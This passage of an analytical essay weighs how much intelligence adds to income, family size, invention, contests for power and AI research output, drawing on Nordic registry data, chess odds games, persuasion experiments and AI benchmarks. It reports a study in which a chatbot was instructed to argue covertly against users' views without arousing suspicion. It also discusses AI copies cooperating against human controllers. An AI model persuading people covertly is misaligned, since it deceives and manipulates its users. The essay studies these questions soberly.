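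If an invention brings these people an extra €1 million in total, its inventor gets about €80,000. Customers also benefit when a product is worth more to them than its price, and so do competitors who learn from the invention and later inventors who build on it. Suppose that everyone outside the firm gains three times as much as the people inside it. The invention is then worth €4 million, and the inventor receives 2% of its value:

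€80,000 / €4,000,000 = 2%

The factor of three is only an illustration, and it would differ greatly between, say, a vaccine and a new shape of bottle.

Income can also exceed what a person contributes. A firm may earn a fortune by taking customers from a rival whose product is nearly as good, while the public gains little. Royalties may continue long after a rival would have made the same invention.

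Income probably understates how steeply technological value rises with ability at the top, because the ablest people probably keep a smaller share of the value they create. Many of them do research that anyone can use for free. A mathematician's salary, for example, does not rise each time an engineer uses one of her theorems. If people at every level of ability kept the same share, income would rise with ability in proportion to the value they created.

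### Ability among the highest earners

Researchers disagree about whether the highest earners are also the ablest. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of Swedish men at different wage levels. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) reports that the researchers thought family resources or luck probably explained extreme success better than ability did. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among high-status occupations such as doctor, judge and professor were unrelated to ability.

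Terviö repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish men, using their earnings in every year from age 35 to 45, and found no plateau. Average ability was roughly the same up to the 40th percentile of earnings, then rose more and more steeply. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile of ability. They were 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who were only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th percentile of earnings. Statistics Finland had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the group's median, which would tend to hide a steep relation near the top.

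*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the comparison to Norway. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the relation between ability and income was steepest among the highest earners in both Finland and Norway, and hardly any of these men had very low scores.

Terviö calls the different Swedish result a mystery. One possible explanation is that the Swedish study counted only wages, while the Finnish figures included business income, so the Swedish results could miss able men who became rich as entrepreneurs. The Swedish sample was also much smaller, at 59,387 men. Its top 1% contained only about 600 people, so the slight drop in their scores may be chance, but this would not explain the plateau, which covers a much larger group.

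Even if the plateau were real, more ability could still raise a person's income. Average ability can stop rising with income among high earners while average income keeps rising with ability among able people.

### Income and children in the same men

Kolk and Barclay (2020), in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, used records on Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 to compare income and reproduction directly. They added up each man's disposable income from age 18 to 45, ranked him against others born in the same year, and divided the ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles, with the highest incomes in the tenth. They also counted his children at age 45 or later. The army's test scores are on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

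| Test score | Average number of children | Average income decile | Share in top income decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 74 | 1.42 | 3.4 | 0.7% |
| 74–81 | 1.69 | 4.2 | 1.4% |
| 81–89 | 1.79 | 4.7 | 2.6% |
| 89–96 | 1.83 | 5.0 | 4.3% |
| 96–104 | 1.85 | 5.5 | 7.5% |
| 104–111 | 1.87 | 6.0 | 12.1% |
| 111–119 | 1.87 | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| 119–126 | 1.89 | 6.9 | 23.9% |
| Above 126 | 1.88 | 7.3 | 30.0% |

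The average income decile in each row is a calculation from Kolk and Barclay's figures for all ten deciles.

Average income and number of children both rise with ability, but about 93% of the increase in children comes below the middle of the ability range, compared with a little over half of the increase in income rank. From the lowest group to the middle one, the average number of children rises by 0.43 and average income by about two deciles. From the middle group to the highest, income rises by almost two more deciles, but the number of children rises by only 0.03.

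More than three-quarters of the increase in the chance of reaching the top income decile comes above the middle ability group. This is partly because the top decile is a high threshold, which favours high scorers even if average income rises steadily with ability. Top scorers were four times as likely as men in the middle group to reach it. But they were only 4% of all the men, so they made up about 12% of the top decile. Ability can therefore raise a man's chance of a high income considerably even though most high earners are not exceptionally able.

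The income figures may understate the return to ability among the highest scorers, many of whom spent part of their twenties studying. About 10% of them obtained a postgraduate qualification, compared with 0.4% of men in the middle group. Those who became researchers probably created value that other people received.

*Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) reports a straight-line estimate of 0.036 more children for each step on a nine-step scale of ability. That is about 0.07 of a child per standard deviation, or 4% of the average of 1.8 children. A 4% difference could matter a great deal over many generations if women showed the same pattern and children inherited enough of the difference in ability. But the straight line overstates the marginal return for an already able man. The middle and highest groups are about two standard deviations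 apart in ability, yet their family sizes differ by less than 2%.

### Why family size levels off

Men with low scores had smaller families mainly because many had no children. In the lowest group, 38% were childless, twice the share in the middle group. Kolk and Barclay attribute this mostly to difficulty finding a partner. Only 45% of the lowest scorers had ever married by age 45, compared with 73% of the highest. Among men who married, the number of children varied little with ability.

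A man who already has a partner gains few more children from being cleverer, because most people want two or three. Men with low scores were more likely than the ablest men to have children with several women. A successful man can father more children where custom allows him several wives, as in some of the societies in von Rueden and Jaeggi's study. In such a society, the number of children could therefore rise more steeply at the top of the ability range, even if intelligence were equally useful for solving problems there.

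Income accounts for only part of the relation between ability and family size. Among men with similar incomes, those with the highest scores had slightly fewer children than those with middling scores. But this difference did not appear when Kolk and Barclay compared brothers, so it may be due to the men's family backgrounds.

Comparing full brothers removes the effect of differences between families in wealth, education and upbringing. Among brothers in the 2019 study, the lowest scorers had 0.56 fewer children than men with middling scores, and the highest scorers had 0.09 more. The relation between scores and number of children was stronger than in the general population, but it still flattened above middling scores. Brothers can differ in health, which may affect both test scores and marriage, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of ability.

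The age at which researchers count children matters too. Among men who became fathers, the lowest scorers had their first child at 27.6 on average and the highest scorers at 31. Before age 30, low scorers had more children than high scorers, but by 45 high scorers had more. Earlier studies often counted children too soon or relied on surveys and school classes that missed many people with low scores. These flaws may help explain why most of those studies found that more able people had fewer children.

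Much of the early research came from eugenicists, who feared that differences in family size would lower the intelligence of later generations. The Swedish conscription records, which cover only men, do not support that fear. They also count against Hanson's suggestion that smaller families offset the advantages of very intelligent people. Other researchers have more often found that women with higher scores have fewer children. A relation between scores and family size that differs between men and women, or changes with customs, is weak evidence of how well people solve problems.

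### Beyond the range of human scores

The highest group in the Swedish table begins at a score of 126, which about one man in 25 exceeded. The table therefore cannot show whether someone like von Neumann would earn or invent much more than an ordinary member of that group. The Olympiad distinguishes among people of higher ability, but its maximum score is 42, even for a mathematician who finds the problems easy.

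Extending a curve beyond these records requires an assumption about its shape. Suppose that 1% of men with average ability become inventors, and 7% of men two standard deviations above average do. A straight line and an exponential curve can both fit these two points exactly, but they give different results at higher abilities. The straight line gives 13% at four standard deviations and 19% at six. The exponential curve, which multiplies the share by seven every two standard deviations, gives 49% at four and an impossible 343% at six.

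It is also unclear where a machine would fall on an IQ scale. A standard deviation describes how much people differ, so a score of 190 would mean six standard deviations above the human average. A machine that answered every question correctly would get the top score, but nobody could tell from that score how far above the best human it was.

Comparisons between individuals also do not show what would happen if everyone became more able. Contestants with higher Olympiad scores may publish more partly because they win university posts that would otherwise go to their rivals. If every contestant scored ten points more and the number of posts stayed the same, total output might rise by less than the 29% calculated earlier. It might also rise by more, because each mathematician would have better colleagues to learn from and better theorems to build on.

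## Evidence from contests for power and influence

The strategic return to intelligence, which is the return that matters in contests for power, depends on the opponents' ability, each side's resources, and luck. A candidate who narrowly loses an election gets no part of the office, whereas a mathematician who loses a university post to a stronger rival can still prove theorems. Chess is a good first example because luck plays little part and the stronger player can give up pieces before the game to make the resources unequal.

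### What an advantage in skill is worth

Chess players have ratings on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a 200-point lead:

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316 ≈ 0.76

A player with a 200-point lead scores about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and 600 points gives 97%. The first 200 points of lead add 26 percentage points to the score, the next 200 add 15, and the 200 after that add 6. Once a player beats an opponent nearly every time, further improvement adds almost nothing to the score against that opponent. If both players improve by 200 points, the gap between them stays the same and neither gains.

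Skill matters less when luck helps decide the outcome. If a coin toss decided half of all games, the player with the 200-point lead would score only 63%, as though the lead were about 90 points. The better player's advantage grows over repeated games. A player who wins 76% of games, with no draws, will win a best-of-seven match 94% of the time. Cleverness should therefore matter less in a war decided by one battle that depends heavily on luck than in a long series of separate contests.

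### How much material skill can replace

The best chess programs have been far stronger than any human for about 20 years, so matches on equal terms are no longer interesting. In odds games, the program starts without one or more pieces. Most of the recent odds games involve Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free program that uses a neural network.

| Human player | Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Score, human first |
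|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 7–3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
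| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

All the named players hold the title of grandmaster, the highest in chess, and Caruana was ranked second in the world. In a game between masters, a player with an extra knight normally wins.

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In their fastest games, played at the same speed, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%. By Elo's formula, that is a change of more than 400 points in nine months, though 16 games are too few for a precise estimate.

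Much of the improvement came from learning how human opponents play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how developers trained a special network on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human play. A player who is a knight down will lose to perfect replies whatever move she chooses, so she does better to look for moves that people tend to answer badly. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but also can't profit from an opponent's habits. Part of Leela's advantage is therefore skill at beating humans in particular, which might help less against a different kind of opponent.

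More time to think can make up for a lack of skill. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which 17 players, some of them masters, had 90 minutes each and an extra rook, while Leela played quickly and had up to 12 games running at once. Leela scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2,166. That score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, or a performance rating of 2,321, which is respectable for a master. In fast games at the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2,909. Most of the nearly 600-point difference comes from how long the humans had to think.

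Benjamin, rated 2,473, won his match with an hour on his clock, while Caruana, a much stronger player, lost badly with three minutes. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum discussion, includes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's report of both results. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

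The Jerusalem report estimates that a player rated about 2,600 would break even with Leela at knight odds in slow games. If so, a player rated 2,800 should score about 76%, so an extra knight and enough time would still let the best humans beat a superhuman opponent. Top players may also improve with practice. Blass expects those who scored 50% against Leela at some handicap to do better in a rematch. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge but was the only player to finish it with a winning score.

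Skill in chess can thus make up for a surprising amount of missing material, but not all of it, since a player with only a king can never checkmate. Chess also leaves out much of what decides real conflicts. Both players see the whole board, the weaker player cannot recruit allies, and neither player can invent a new piece.

### Company heads and politicians

If intelligence were the main route to power, the most powerful people would be among the most intelligent. Swedish conscription tests, which also supplied the data on income and family size, allow a direct check. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom had headed companies. It defines large companies as those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

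The median head of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, which puts him about 14 IQ points above average. He outscored 92% of men in the psychologists' interview, which assessed qualities such as persistence, independence and emotional stability, and he was taller than 74%. In predicting who would head a company of any size, the interview had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Ten extra centimetres of height went with about the same advantage as nine extra IQ points.

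Half of the heads of large companies came from the top 17% of men in cognitive ability. A man in that group was about five times as likely to get such a job as a man outside it. But judging from the figures, only about 150 men held these jobs, so the chance for a man in the top group was only roughly one in 3,000. More than 100 times as many men with a better combination of the three traits worked as lower-level managers. The three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

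Swedish politicians also score above average on the same kind of test. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked test scores to election records and found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. Men who stood for local office and lost scored lower than those who won. Family background does not explain most of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70% as large as the gap between elected politicians and the population.

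Doctors had higher cognitive scores than any of these groups of politicians or company heads. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but the military rated them among the lowest for leadership. Some very able people prefer medicine or research, so the average leader looks less exceptional than if everyone had wanted power. But many able managers never reached the top, which suggests that preference is only part of the explanation.

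Intelligence evidently helps Swedes gain power, but a moderate amount is usually enough when combined with other qualities and luck. The records show less about what intelligence adds once someone has power. A prime minister of ordinary ability can employ brilliant economists and generals, so a government's decisions may draw on much more intelligence than its leader's test score indicates.

### Persuasion by machines

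Politicians and company heads get much of their power by persuading people, and researchers can test directly how well machines persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

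The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 12.9 points more. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

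The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Without that limit, the AI produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information in the same time rather than from a deeper understanding of the issues or of people. Much of Leela's advantage also came from speed.

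In politics, persuaders also face opponents. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading AI models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements, and that some models were better than others. If opposing efforts simply cancel, a campaign that uses AI against a rival with elite debaters gains the difference, 4.6 points. That gain falls to zero if the rival obtains an equally good system, although each system is as persuasive as before.

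Persuasion also requires attention, which people may refuse to give. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI could avoid this problem by hiding its aim. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot, which behaved normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.

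This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the second to the 64th. The comparison may overstate the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the conversation, before it could fade. Small effects can still matter in a close election. If covert persuasion made one voter in 100 switch sides, the margin would change by two percentage points.

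### Conquest without a difference in intelligence

Some historical shifts in power were far larger than these. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru. There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests show that a small group can gain enormous power without greater intelligence.

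Weapons explain only part of the outcome. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour, guns and horses, which their opponents had never faced. They had invented none of these, but inherited them from centuries of work by other people. Despite these advantages, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox, which had arrived with another Spanish force, then killed a large part of the city's population, including its new ruler. When Cortés besieged the city the next year, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other places that resented Aztec rule. In Peru, Atahualpa had only just won a civil war, and many of the Incas' subjects later helped the Spaniards.

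Pánfilo de Narváez's failed expedition is a rough comparison. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men and similar weapons, but found no empire to seize and no lasting allies. Only four of his men eventually reached Mexico.

Cortés's own ability probably mattered. Through his interpreter Malintzin he learned which cities hated the Aztecs, and he exploited their quarrels skilfully. But the quarrels predated him, and the Tlaxcalans were also using him to defeat an old enemy. Information also mattered. Atahualpa walked into an ambush at Cajamarca without knowing that Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler 13 years earlier.

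The conquests therefore provide little evidence about what greater intelligence would add if everything else were equal, but they suggest how its gains in technology could become strategic gains. A group that could invent better weapons, or cure a disease that was killing its opponents, would have some of the Spaniards' advantages if it could develop the weapons or the cure before its rivals reacted.

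### Politics in a forager camp

The evolutionary record may be more relevant to these contests than to engineering, because foragers also formed alliances, spread gossip, deceived one another and competed for leadership. If human brains evolved largely to outwit other humans, as Yudkowsky suggests, the fitness return to intelligence already includes the benefit of outwitting rivals. A modest fitness return might then mean that being slightly cleverer than one's rivals brings little power.

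Forager politics gives some support to the idea that people who can unite against anyone who tries to dominate them limit what strength or cunning can achieve. The anthropologist Richard Lee described a !Kung man named /Twi who had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight and killed him together. Many foragers also mock a successful hunter's catch to keep him from becoming arrogant. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat with bows or guns, makes a side's strength proportional to the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of their number. By that rule, one man would have to be nine times as effective as each of three opponents to match them.

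Even for strategy, though, the fitness return mixes two things, the chance of winning and the value of the prize. Suppose two equally able foragers compete for a marriage that would give the winner half a child more than the loser. One of them becomes better at politics by the equivalent of ten Elo points, which raises his chance of success from 50% to 51.4%. He can expect only 0.007 more children:

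0.014 × 0.5 = 0.007

If two presidential candidates are equally matched and one improves by the same amount, her chance of winning also rises to 51.4%, but the prize is control of a country. The strategic return is the same, and a small fitness return would understate its importance. A very large prize, such as competition for mates can bring, would overstate it.

The analogy also fails when one side is far more able than the other. Foragers competed with people much like themselves, and when a useful mutation spread, their rivals' descendants had it too. Evolution therefore selected mainly among small differences in ability. No forager had an advantage over others in camp like that of Leela, a chess engine that can play humans without one of its rooks. The effect of a small lead reveals little about the effect of a large one. Under Elo's formula, a 10-point lead barely changes a player's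 expected score, while an 800-point lead raises it to 99%.

A clever forager could talk to only a few people at a time, and everyone else in the camp could combine against him. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, and if its copies cooperate, it need not be outnumbered. But it depends on electricity and computers, whereas even the most unpopular forager had his own body and could gather his own food. As long as people control the electricity and computers, they can stop the system without out-arguing it.

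Foragers also fought with weapons that everyone in the camp knew how to make. A poisoned arrow let the weakest man kill the strongest, and a better arrow would not have stayed secret for long. A modern company or army can keep an invention to itself for years, so its engineers' intelligence may bring it power that no forager could have gained through cunning. We cannot estimate how much power from the number of children foragers raised.

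## Measurements of AI systems in research and paid work

Researchers can measure the technological return to intelligence more directly with AI systems than by inferring it from skulls or family sizes. They can give systems of different ability the same problem, equipment and time, and compare the results.

### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made such a comparison using eight problems in AI research, including choosing data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. A sample problem is to select the best 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) for training a small model from about five billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages.

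The system under test describes an experiment, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes all the code, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The first system then decides what to try next. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same conditions without AI advice. They compared each system with the best expert attempt on each problem. If a system needs 20 hours on the chip to match what the expert achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match a 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including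 salary. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

Every system had the same chip and the same assistant, so differences in the multiplier come from better choices of experiments. In the earlier notation, these differences come close to measuring ∂*V*/∂*c* for one kind of research, although "one model generation" is not a unit of intelligence.

The size of the return depends on how one measures output. Since December 2025 the leading systems' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months both before and after that date. The two rates can differ because late improvements take so long. Suppose an expert gains ten points in the first 20 hours and only one more in the next 20. A system that reaches 11 points in 20 hours has a multiplier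 of 2 because it took half the time the expert needed, though it was only one point ahead of the expert at 20 hours.

The problems suit AI systems partly because they come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

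None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent something. The experiment shows that better judgement gets results from known methods sooner, but not how much it helps in finding new ones.

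### Whole jobs for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

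In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model it introduced.

The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but this does not mean that the agents became sixteen times as able. Imagine a project with ten steps, all of which must go right. An agent that gets each step right 69% of the time will complete 2.4% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 91.5% of the time will complete 41%:

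0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

Reliability on each step rises by only a third. Clients pay for finished work, so an improvement can be worth very little for years and then a great deal within months. Foragers rarely need to reach a threshold before an improvement is useful, because 10% more meat helps however much they already catch.

Part of the increase came from stronger scaffolding (the programs that let a model use tools and check its work), which the Center for AI Safety used for its newer results. A client would still have to reject the best agent's work on more than half of the index's projects. The 41% it completed acceptably would be a smaller share of all freelance work, because the index leaves out physical work and jobs that require continual contact with a client.

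### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need telescopes or patients, and a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. If a shortage of equipment limits the returns to intelligence in other fields, those returns should be unusually high in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from August 2026 on open problems in fields including high-dimensional geometry and cryptography. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as the cost per problem, not the total for all ten. Under either reading, the tokens for each result cost less than a mathematician's monthly salary. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent similar amounts on and failed to solve.

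For a larger release in October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors.

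Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If the model spent as much on every problem it failed to solve, each success really took about 32 hours:

3 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32

That is still very little for a research result, but a count of 372 gives a minor lemma the same weight as a famous theorem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* addresses this by having mathematicians sort open problems by significance. It also accepts, based on results up to July 2026, that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

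The most famous example came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is valid whoever is right, but the dispute affects how much of the achievement to attribute to the agents' own ideas.

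### Intelligence, numbers and speed

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. It is unclear whether the proof came from intelligence or from more work than any mathematics department could pay for.

A simple calculation shows how the two combine. If one attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

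1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain |

In a single attempt, the first two systems would both look useless. With 10,000 attempts, only one of them would be likely to solve the problem. More attempts can therefore make a difference in ability more valuable, until both systems are almost sure to succeed. Real agents may share findings and divide up the work, so the formula is only a rough guide to what happened with Navier–Stokes. Nobody has reported whether 100 agents, or 10,000 copies of an older model, would have found the proof.

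Generating many answers helps only if there is a way to recognise the correct one among thousands of wrong ones. The proof checker Lean can do this for mathematical proofs with little computation. A drug company has to test candidate molecules on cells, then animals, then people, so it gains much more from a system that suggests 20 good candidates than from one that suggests 10,000 mediocre ones.

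*TasteVal* includes a test of how far extra thinking can replace a better model. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer while experiments were running. Its compute multiplier rose by 38%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress in new models, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. Its total cost rose by 53%. With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 performed about as well as Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more to run.

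More computing power was a poor substitute for ability when the difference in ability was large. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, used its full 40 hours on the chip to produce results that the expert matched with about 7% as much compute. Older systems often found one workable solution and spent most of the remaining time adjusting its settings, so another 40 hours would probably have led to more adjustments.

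Speed and numbers are still advantages of machines, and people deciding whether to build them need not care how much of the output comes from intelligence in a narrow sense. But the source of the output matters for predicting progress in mathematics, because further progress requires more chips if the number of copies was decisive, whereas a better model could bring the same progress on existing chips if ability was decisive.

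### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Amodei's comparison with planes and pilots comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could do for medicine, science and the economy. He calls the extra payoff from more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists several things that can limit progress on a task: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems such as the weather, laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

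In Jones's model, the short-run gain from better AI depends on AI's share of research spending, so it could differ greatly between fields. If AI accounted for 90% of the cost of a mathematics project and 10% of the cost of a drug trial, a 1% improvement in AI would speed up the project by 0.9% and the trial by 0.1%.

Suppose a biology project takes four months of thinking and eight of testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 8.4 months and the laboratory completes 1.4 times as many projects a year. If thinking takes no time at all, it completes 1.5 times as many, which is the most that faster thinking alone can achieve.

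Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that other factors limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it can gradually be used to get around them. A better scientist can design an experiment that answers two questions at once, or invent an instrument that gives the answer in an hour. He also thinks that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients. If the thinking in the example were both faster and good enough to halve the testing, each project would take 4.4 months and the laboratory would complete 2.7 times as many projects.

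*TasteVal* supports Amodei on this point, at least for AI research. Running experiments is the slow part of that work, and better judgement cut the time they took by more than half. Better judgement may save less time in experiments on patients, because a disease can take years to develop regardless of what the researchers know.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. A growing backlog can help a laboratory by giving it better ideas to choose from, but it also means that the next hour AI saves on generating hypotheses will be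 worth less than the last.

The effects on the whole economy are harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

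These figures average over firms that use older systems, use them badly or do not use them, so they do not measure how useful the best systems are. They also exclude benefits that nobody pays for. A proof about fluid flow, for example, adds nothing to this year's output, and a chatbot's users may value it at far more than its price. But the figures are evidence against the idea that greater ability is enough to raise output quickly.

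### The case for limits

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected this gap between ability and output. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They benefited much later, after rearranging their buildings, machines and workers to use power that was available anywhere on the floor. Similarly, a hospital cannot benefit fully from an AI system until it has changed its procedures and found out where the system makes mistakes, and it can learn some of this only through years of cautious use.

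They also doubt that superhuman ability is possible in most tasks that matter. Chess computers are far better than any human because chess rewards calculation and people calculate slowly. But they expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They also object to explaining human power by human brains. Our ancestors thousands of years ago had much the same biology, and we can do more than they could because we have better knowledge and tools, which now include AI.

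This last argument draws on the value of a shared stock of knowledge. It is a good reason not to attribute all human progress to individual intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect little from machines. AI systems can also use the knowledge that made an ordinary engineer so much more productive than a forager, and it should raise the value of their intelligence in the same way.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reply that even cautious professions often adopt AI quickly. Doctors, for example, began asking chatbots about their cases without waiting for hospitals to redesign anything. They also see no reason why human ability should be near the limit. Some later results support them. AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did, although the task did not involve persuading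 anyone to act against their own interests, and in research mathematics there turned out to be a great deal of room for performance above the human level.

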